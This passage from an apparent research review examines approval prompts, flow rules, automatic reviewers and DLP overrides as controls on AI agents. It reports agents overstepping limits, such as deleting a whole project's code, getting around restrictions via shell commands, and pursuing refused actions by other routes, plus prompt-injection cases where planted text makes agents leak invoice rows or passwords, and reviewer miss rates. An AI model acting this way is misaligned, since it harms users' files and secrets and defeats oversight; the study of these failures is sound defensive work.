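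Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules prompted them to review 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved about 90% of the overreach actions that ran.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller may be happy for an assistant to make. Excluding that call, the approval rates were still 32% for people who approved each action, 40% for those helped by the model and 61% for those with their own rules. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about similar examples. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had said "never" to an example and later got a prompt for an action of that kind, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

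### Why fewer prompts did not mean better decisions

Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but mostly by removing the wrong ones. The 35 people in the rules group would have faced 630 prompts if they had approved every action, but faced 381. Of the 249 that disappeared, 175 were for five necessary actions that no rule covered, such as adding the trip to a calendar. The participants' own "allow" and "never" rules removed only 74, about two per person. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the middle of a task.

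All the private information that the assistant tried to read was outside the user's request, so the firmer rule "never" would have stopped this overreach without blocking any useful action. But participants could not know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

The group helped by the model gives a cleaner test of whether people judge better when they see fewer prompts. The model removed eight prompts, all for necessary actions, and left the same seven overreach actions for people to judge. This group refused no more of the overreach actions than people who saw all 18 prompts. They spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for people who saw all 18, but perhaps only because the easiest prompts were gone.

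This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much habituation, in which case removing some of them could not have reduced it much. Fewer prompts are more likely to help someone who would otherwise answer 50 or 100 in a session.

It is less clear why people with their own rules approved so much more of what they saw. Those who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it, so the people who did get prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That could raise the approval rate for prompts, but it can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less, because the group's total includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps participants felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious cases, but Yan's design can't settle the question. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

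In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. Among those who didn't notice the attack, people who saw stronger warnings often trusted the agent more afterward. Several said the warnings made them feel safe.

Attention can also lapse much sooner than after 50 prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. People found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attention fades after a visible failure. Across the experiment, participants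 were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, so asking people whether they are paying attention would not reveal the problem.

In that experiment, people spent minutes reviewing finished work, whereas answering an approval prompt takes seconds. If the pattern carries over to approval prompts, an operator who plants fake attacks to keep users alert would have to do so very often.

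Flow rules are a better basis for removing approval prompts than Yan's four categories, because they keep the prompts for actions that untrusted data may have influenced or that may leak secrets. But an agent that has read only trusted data could still buy the lounge pass without triggering an integrity rule, and people in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action refused that purchase about two-thirds of the time.

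### Prompts that describe consequences

Another way to improve decisions is to change what each prompt tells the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approval request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file has an ordinary name. The user can detect the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from.

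Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different kind of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The most detailed prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact call, and describes what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the auditor example, the description explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The prompt links each claim to the recorded events behind it but doesn't include a judgment on whether the action breaks the restriction.

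| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The call, the restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

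Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first kind of prompt to the last. About three-quarters of the drop came from adding facts, and the rest came from rearranging them to show the consequence. The effect of rearranging is uncertain. The last prompt had 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those two prompts.

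Better prompts also take longer and lead people to refuse more harmless requests. This was worthwhile in the experiment, where half the requests were malicious. If only 1 request in 1,000 were malicious and people behaved the same way, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would raise a user's chance of stopping the malicious request from 45% to 76%. It would also increase the time spent on the 1,000 prompts from 4.5 hours to over 9, and the number of harmless requests refused from about 83 to about 142. Over that many prompts, people would probably read less and approve more, so both chances would fall.

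A prompt also has to be easy to check. Li and colleagues compared a fixed notice, a reminder that stayed on the screen and an alert that interrupted the user. The share of people who noticed a risk was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The alert raised the share from 9.8% to 50% in a task that involved checking search results, but only from 9.3% to 15% in one that involved judging whether emails were genuine. Interrupting the user should therefore help more when an approval prompt names one payee and amount than when it asks the user to endorse a long document.

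The monitor that supplies facts for the consequence prompt can also block actions itself. It tracks which data went into each file, much as flow labels do. Hossain and colleagues tested it separately, without people. In 120 malicious runs per model, it cut those with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, the agents completed 4 fewer of the 120 harmless runs. The volunteers judged a different set of requests, so the two results are not directly comparable. But where the monitor can recognise a violation, blocking it avoids relying on the user's attention.

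### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how people answer prompts triggered by flow rules, although several come close. Hossain and colleagues' best prompt shows where the data came from, but their volunteers judged a fixed set of requests that no flow rule had selected. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested prompts triggered by requests that exceed limits the user has already set, not by labels on the data behind those requests. Each of its 16 participants tried two interfaces on six tasks, four of which involved a request beyond such a limit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied what influences people's decisions to let an agent use their data, in order to automate those decisions, but did not test whether people notice an attack.

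The results of these studies may not carry over to agents with flow rules, where users see fewer prompts and a larger share of them involve real risk. Most prompts are still harmless, however, as they were in *Trident*'s tests even when every run contained an attack. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so users could learn to ignore these prompts too, only more slowly. The prompts may also be harder to understand. If few people knew what a phone permission allowed, few may know what it means for an agent's context to be untrusted.

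A direct test would randomly assign people to approve either every consequential action or only those that the flow rules would block. The same harmful request would appear at the same point in everyone's work, perhaps as prompt 60 for one group and prompt 15 for the other. Researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests and keep harmful requests rare. In the studies by Vance, Yan, Hossain and their colleagues, more than a third of the prompts were for actions that people should have questioned, which may have kept them alert.

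A test with about 100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true refusal rates of 5% and 17%. Detecting a rise from 13.6% to 17% with the same probability would take about 1,750 people per group. Ideally, the test would last several weeks and use people's own files and accounts, just as the app-store experiment used students' own phones.

A third group could endorse whole documents instead of approving single calls, since nobody has measured which protects the user better.

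## Usage records, incident reports and interviews from deployed agents

Experiments with volunteers and paid testers don't settle how people treat approval prompts in their own work, when their own files are at risk. The fullest records come from Claude Code, because Anthropic has published figures on what its users approve and which prompts they turn off. Very little of the evidence concerns flow rules, which few released products have, but it does show what those rules would have to replace.

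### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97% and suggested that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that on its own. Let b be the share of requests that a careful person would refuse, and d the share of those bad requests that the user actually refuses. If the user never refuses a harmless request:

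Approval rate = 1 − b × d

An approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. A user who catches every bad request approves 97% if 3 requests in 100 are bad, but so does a user who catches only 15% of them if 20 in 100 are bad. If only 1 in 1,000 is bad, the approval rate is 99.9% for a user who catches every bad request and 100% for one who catches none. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says, but it doesn't report what share of requests are bad. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

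Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything the agent shows them. This rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because users also reject plans to ask for ordinary changes before the work starts, such as a different library. But it suggests that they engage more with a question they can judge, which is a reason to ask them about whole plans instead of single commands. Flow control could use plan approval, because a plan that the user approves before the agent reads anything untrusted is a trusted instruction. Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent hasn't read yet remain difficult.

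Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides better evidence of inattention. Every tester saw a command they should have refused, and 86% approved it.

### Prompts that users switch off

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

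These are very broad standing exceptions. Once a rule allows any Python program to run, the prompts can't be relied on to prevent any particular flow of data out of the user's files. The 97% figure also excludes these choices because it covers only the prompts that people still saw.

In a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, users have chosen a setting in which the agent never asks for approval, so every prompt from a flow rule is an extra interruption. This limits Kolluri and colleagues' argument that flow rules reduce the number of approvals users have to give.

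### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. (This is a different team from the one behind RTBAS.) Most reports came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of vulnerabilities. In 158 of them, an agent did confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any damage.

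Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these the agent had run without asking, in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, and 6 involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, gives too little information because it looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

The larger number covers cases where no prompt appeared, not cases where the user ignored one, and it doesn't show that a prompt would have helped. The reports also don't give a rate of harm, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong or a prompt prevented damage, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph.

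Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports, while in 130 the model took an action the user didn't want. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. No untrusted text steered it and no secret left the machine, so a flow rule would have allowed the deletion. Among incidents and attacks whose effect is known, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Leaks may be undercounted, since a victim notices a missing folder much sooner than a copied password. Even so, most of the damage that coding-agent users complain about comes from overreach or error, which flow rules would prevent only by chance.

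Zhong and colleagues also found 77 reports in which an agent got around a restriction through the shell, for example by using an ordinary command to read a file that its built-in reading tool couldn't open because of the restriction. Their remedy, YoloFS, is a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user reviews them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less user interaction than the agent's usual safeguards and matched their 99% success rate. The user can undo edits and deletions but not the exposure of a password the agent has already read, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

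### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described reading nothing and shipping the result once it passed a test.

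The survey respondents are volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overrate their diligence. Their answers are more useful for showing what prompts them to check more carefully. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. More than half would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%), or full administrator rights (56.1%).

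Some of these boundaries resemble confidentiality labels, but practitioners' attitude to reading differs from how flow control treats it. In the survey, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Under flow control, however, reading is the step that changes the context label. A user who approves every read and then gets a prompt about an ordinary message may not see how the prompt relates to the earlier reads.

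Refusing a request is also ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to say whether they are ruling out one action or every way of achieving the same result. A flow rule blocks every route for the flows it covers, provided the monitor tracks every tool through which data can leave. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a workspace to change one project, but the agent also changed others, which its permission allowed.

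### What products offer instead of flow rules

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from research papers, with five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most relied on frequent permission prompts. The usual alternative was a model that reviewed actions for the user, often with little explanation or control.

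ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permissions for them to set and opened Gmail freely. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. Codex disclosed automatic review more openly, as a setting that was off by default, but users could only turn it on for all tools or none.

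Michael and Roesner looked for three properties in 21 proposals: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None of the proposals had all three. Prudentia was among the closest, but it fell short because it relies on the user to approve exceptions.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 systems that were in production as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while running, 16 let users limit where the agent could act, and 14 accepted written rules. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight research papers had proposed such labels. Wang and colleagues think labeling data would be too demanding for users, who would have to reason about where each piece came from.

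They also find no production system that automatically checks actions against the user's intent, and take the industry's choices as evidence that human involvement is more reliable. That inference is weak because an approval prompt is easy to build and moves responsibility to the user, so companies could favour prompts even if prompts protected people badly. The finding was also soon out of date. Claude Code already offered such a check as an option in the spring, and Anthropic made it the default for many subscribers in August.

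### Automatic review

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the review has two stages:

1. A fast check answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the fast check objects, the model looks again and reasons about the action before deciding.

If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

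Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session of 200 tool calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17 calls, while the two stages together would wrongly block fewer than one. However, the second stage also lets more bad actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because, with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite its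 history.

Results on other kinds of work can be much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 system-administration tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because the reviewer doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload. The reviewer has also changed since their tests.

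Those changes came partly from the work of Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company that Anthropic hired to attack auto mode. The share of Apollo's attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when recent Claude models ran without the reviewer, so the models resisted almost all of these attacks on their own and the test barely measures what the reviewer added. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for that year, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

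*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a block. FIDES-style rules caused a block in more than half of the AgentDojo runs described earlier, but the tasks were very different. Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the keenest users adopted it first.

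### Manual and automatic sessions compared

Anthropic examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

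These users chose their own mode, and there are signs that they chose according to risk. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm. There is probably also a bias in the other direction, because auto mode sessions can run for hours, which gives more time for something to go wrong.

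Counting only flagged sessions also makes the result depend on how many sessions are flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, and each group contained 20 with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones in total, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were in total.

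The result is evidence against auto mode being much more dangerous than the approvals it replaces. To test whether it is safer, Anthropic could randomly assign new users to one mode or the other and count harmful incidents in every session. The staggered rollout, which reached individual and team subscribers before large companies, might also allow a comparison over time.

### What a reviewer promises and what a flow rule promises

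A reviewer with a 7% miss rate lets through about 7 in 100 attacks like those in the test. This average doesn't guarantee that any particular upload or payment is safe, and the rate can change when the attacks do. Retries add to the risk. If an attacker can cause three attempts before Claude Code turns to the user, and each has an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 20% of the time (1 − 0.93³). A real attacker would learn from the failures and might succeed more often.

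If the labels and checks are right, a flow rule's guarantee about each action holds however many times an attacker tries. Microsoft gives this as the reason not to rely on statistical defences alone for security. But a flow rule depends only on where data came from, not on whether the action makes sense.

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so that text planted in them can't influence its decisions. Anthropic accepts that the reviewer therefore can't tell whether the agent found the name "job abc123" in a query or made it up. A label would record where the name came from, but it wouldn't show that the job belongs to a colleague who never asked anyone to cancel it.

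The two methods would therefore complement each other. Flow rules would block the few flows that must never happen, and a reviewer would check for overreach. Auto mode already has a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. But a model still classifies each action, so this category doesn't provide the same kind of guarantee as a flow rule. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

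### Flow rules in released software

Developers can already try flow rules in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. A version of FIDES has been part of its Python package since May 2026, marked as experimental. When a call breaks a flow rule, Microsoft's documentation gives the developer three options:

- Block the call and return an error to the agent. This is the default.
- Show the user an approval prompt that names the tool and the label behind the refusal, and run the call if the user agrees.
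- Let everything run but keep tracking the labels, as a trial of the rules before they take effect.

The documentation's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may read both, but reading the file makes its context private, so the framework blocks the comment. In the approval setting, a user can still publish the passwords by clicking "yes" without reading the request.

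Forgetting to label a tool can undo part of this protection. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the launch announcement, says the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. The documentation now says the default is untrusted and public. The new default is safer against prompt injection but not against leaks, because the output of an unlabelled tool that reads the payroll still counts as public.

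Microsoft also lists label creep among the limitations. To limit it, developers can remove untrusted text from the context, and one idea under consideration is to let labels expire when the framework summarizes a long conversation. A summary can still carry a planted instruction, so removing its label would treat unchecked text as trusted.

Neither the documentation nor the announcement reports how many developers use the feature, how often its rules block a call or how users answer the prompts. The trial setting could provide part of this data. A trial run goes the same way as it would with the rules in force until the first violation, so the share of runs with at least one violation measures how often the rules would interfere in real work. The total number of violations is less informative because the agent might have changed course after a real refusal. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line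 coding agent, has similar experimental rules, but users have to switch them on and they cover only some tools.

GitHub uses integrity labels in its Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on software projects. According to GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the system ranks each issue, comment and code change by its author's standing in the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. An agent sees only items at or above a level that the project sets. A maintainer can endorse a stranger's comment with a single click, by giving it a thumbs-up that raises it to "approved". The system also tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them.

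The filter removes items before the agent reads them, so the context stays at the chosen integrity level and no later action needs to be blocked for integrity. The agent instead loses utility because it never sees the removed items. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) gives a rare count from actual use. In one week around the end of March, the filter removed items 439 times across 13 runs. Two workflows for sorting incoming issues accounted for 315 of these, or 72%.

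Sorting issues requires reading what outsiders write, and GitHub advises setting a lower level for this work than the "approved" that these workflows required. The log doesn't show how many of the hidden items were spam and how many were genuine reports that an agent should have sorted. An agent could still finish its run and report success without seeing the hidden items.

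## Data loss prevention as a precedent: false alarms and user overrides

Employers were using data loss prevention (DLP) software to restrict the flow of data long before AI agents. It scans staff emails, shared files and uploads for sensitive content, and warns or stops the sender when it finds any. Most DLP rules go by what the content looks like rather than where it came from. They also block many harmless actions, which organisations have long dealt with, often by letting the sender override the block.

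### How the software recognises sensitive content

The simplest detectors look for patterns. A payment card number, for example, usually has 16 digits, with or without spaces or hyphens. As Microsoft's *What is data loss prevention?* explains, the software combines such a pattern with other clues, such as nearby keywords. It can also check the last digit of a card number, which is calculated from the others. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this check, so an order number in an email about a card payment can trigger a false alarm.

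Fingerprinting finds copies of documents that a company already knows are sensitive. The software cuts each document into short overlapping passages, computes a code for each passage, and looks for the same codes in outgoing files. It can find a paragraph that someone has pasted into a new document, but not a paraphrase or a translation. It also raises false alarms when a secret contract shares standard clauses with ordinary ones.

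Classifiers trained on examples of sensitive and ordinary documents can flag a new memo about a merger even if it contains no telltale number. Hart, Manadhata and Johnson (2011), in *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention*, tested classifiers on confidential documents that had become public, some through WikiLeaks. The classifiers missed fewer than 3% of the sensitive documents, and fewer than 1% of the documents they flagged were harmless.

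### Warnings, blocks and overrides

In Microsoft Purview, the suite that contains the company's DLP tools, a rule can warn the sender, block the action but allow an override, or block it outright. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* gives an example with all three:

1. If a document with fewer than five items of personal data goes to colleagues, the user sees a warning.
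2. If a document with more than five items goes to colleagues, Purview blocks it, but the user can override the block by giving a business reason.
3. If a document with more than five items goes outside the company, Purview blocks it and allows no override.

The second rule allows an override because staff sometimes need to share personal data with each other. Users can also report a match as a false positive. Purview logs these reports and the reasons for overrides, and administrators can use them to adjust the rules.

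Samuel Merritt University's *Microsoft DLP Emailing of Sensitive Data*, a guide for the university's email users, explains that the sender can report that the detection is wrong, or acknowledge sending sensitive data on purpose and in line with policy. In some cases the sender sees only a simpler message with a "Send anyway" button.

An override can cover more than the sender realises, even though it resembles the approval of one exact call. When a document matches several rules, Purview shows a message only for the most restrictive one. Overriding that rule also overrides every other rule the document matched. An employee with a good reason for sharing customers' bank details may therefore also release health records in the same file.

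### Why most alarms are false

Violations are rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose a company sends a million emails, of which 1,000 break the rules. The detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other emails:

True alarms: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

False alarms: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

Share of alarms that are right: 950 / 20,930 ≈ 4.5%

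Changing the detector's settings trades one kind of error for the other. The error rates in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Violations caught | Harmless emails flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 990 | 59,940 | 1.6% |
| 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 800 | 1,998 | 28.6% |

A detector that catches 95% of violations would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless emails for half of its alarms to be correct.

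A high override rate, like a high approval rate for coding agents, therefore doesn't prove that employees are careless. In the example where 95% of blocks are false alarms, employees who overrode every false alarm and no true ones would override 95% of all blocks.

Hart and colleagues' results look far better than those in the table, but the share of alarms that are false depends on how many of the test documents are sensitive. If 1,000 in a million emails were violations, a classifier that caught 97% of them could raise only about ten false alarms, or one per 100,000 harmless emails, for 99% of its alarms to be right. To establish a rate that low, a tester would need to run about 300,000 harmless documents through the classifier without a false alarm.

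Measured false-positive rates from working DLP systems are hard to find. Cyberhaven, a DLP vendor, surveyed 300 security leaders, who estimated that on average 51% of their DLP alerts were false positives. Cyberhaven has an interest in the problem, since it sells software that tracks where data came from and recommends such tracking as a remedy.

### What hospitals have counted

Purview records every override under the name "DLP rule undo". An employer could easily count them, but neither Microsoft nor its customers appear to have published override rates. The closest comparison with measured override rates is hospital software that warns prescribers about risky prescriptions and lets them override the warning.

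*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the type of alert, since allergy and dose warnings fail in different ways.

Even when override rates are high, most overrides can be justified. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" warnings about drug combinations in a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about 1 reviewed override in 40 led to a change. Many alarms were false because the software checked for interactions over too long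 a period or didn't account for facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. Nearly half of the warnings were about a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

A lower override rate doesn't mean the remaining overrides are safer. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software had screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. But in a sample of 496 overrides, reviewers judged 158, or 32%, inappropriate, including some that put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the share among all prescribers may be lower. Still, one would expect this share to rise when a system removes false alarms, because that also removes overrides that were obviously right.

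The reasons people enter for overriding a warning are not always informative. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings. The most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). Both are promises, and a reviewer can't tell from the entry whether the doctor kept them.

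Override decisions may be worse in offices than in hospitals. A doctor usually has more information about the patient than the software has and is responsible for the outcome. An employee who shares a file may not know who is allowed to read it, and a leak often harms someone else.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh a rule's burdens against its benefits, and that an organisation should manage employees' willingness to comply as it manages money. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide deck that covers the idea, adds that the burden accumulates over tasks and that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one.

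This differs from habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a prompt. An employee whose compliance budget is used up may read a warning, understand it and decide to get around it, so varying the warning's appearance would not help. The effect of a flow-rule prompt would also depend on everything else the employer asks of employees, such as changing passwords and using slow encrypted connections. Seventeen interviews can suggest how people make these decisions, but not how many prompts they will accept.

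The best counts of workarounds come from *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), which analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. Fifty-three said that security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had used practices the company hadn't prescribed. One asked outside senders to change a file's extension so that it would get through. Another copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, because this was quicker than following the policy. Thirteen mentioned that staff used colleagues' accounts while they waited for their own access.

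These employees cared about security, since 108 of the 118 said they took active measures to protect information. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term shadow security for cases where staff replace an unworkable rule with their own, which may not address the real risk. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 interviews, also points to the conflict between security and productive work. The 118 employees all volunteered and worked for one company, so the counts are not a reliable estimate of how common workarounds are elsewhere.

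None of these workarounds would appear in a log of overrides. An employer that replaced overrides with outright blocks could record fewer violations even as employees copied more files to memory sticks. An override leaves a record, which is a good reason to allow one when a mistake would do limited damage. Agent users can avoid the controls even more easily when they can turn prompts off or write a broad allow-rule.

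### How organisations reduce the alarms

Microsoft recommends running a new DLP policy in Purview's simulation mode first. This mode records every match without blocking anything, so administrators can find the rules that would interrupt ordinary work. But real leaks continue during the trial, and administrators can't see how people would react to a block, including whether they would override it or work around it. The match count may also be too high, because the setting that stops later rules from running after an earlier match doesn't work in simulation mode.

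Thresholds prevent alarms about small amounts of data, but they can leave gaps. In Microsoft's three-rule example, a company wants to prevent all external sharing of personal data, but its only rule for external sharing applies to more than five items. An employee could send an outsider the details of 40 customers in ten files, with four customers in each, without triggering any of the three rules.

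Exceptions remove a known source of false alarms. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* gives the example of a company whose product numbers look like European tax numbers. After users repeatedly report these matches as false, an administrator excludes anything that fits the product number pattern. This stops the false alarms with little effort, but a real tax number that fits the same pattern may now pass too. Unlike an override, the exclusion applies to everyone and leaves no decision for a reviewer to examine.

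Reviewing the reasons users give for overrides keeps the rules strict but takes time. At one minute each, the 20,930 alarms in the earlier example would take 349 hours to review, or almost nine working weeks, and at most 950 of them would be violations. If reviewers read only a sample, a false reason will probably go unnoticed.

Tuning also has to continue after launch. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, warns that upcoming improvements to Purview's built-in detectors will change what existing policies match, and advises organisations to test for unexpected blocks and gaps. Exceptions written for the old detectors may no longer fit.

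### Current rules for AI assistants

Microsoft has extended DLP to Copilot, its assistant for office work. According to Microsoft, when a prompt contains sensitive data, a rule can block the whole answer or block only web searches, so that Copilot can still use the company's own documents. A rule can also exclude files and emails with certain sensitivity labels, such as "Highly Confidential". Copilot may still cite an excluded file but can't use its contents.

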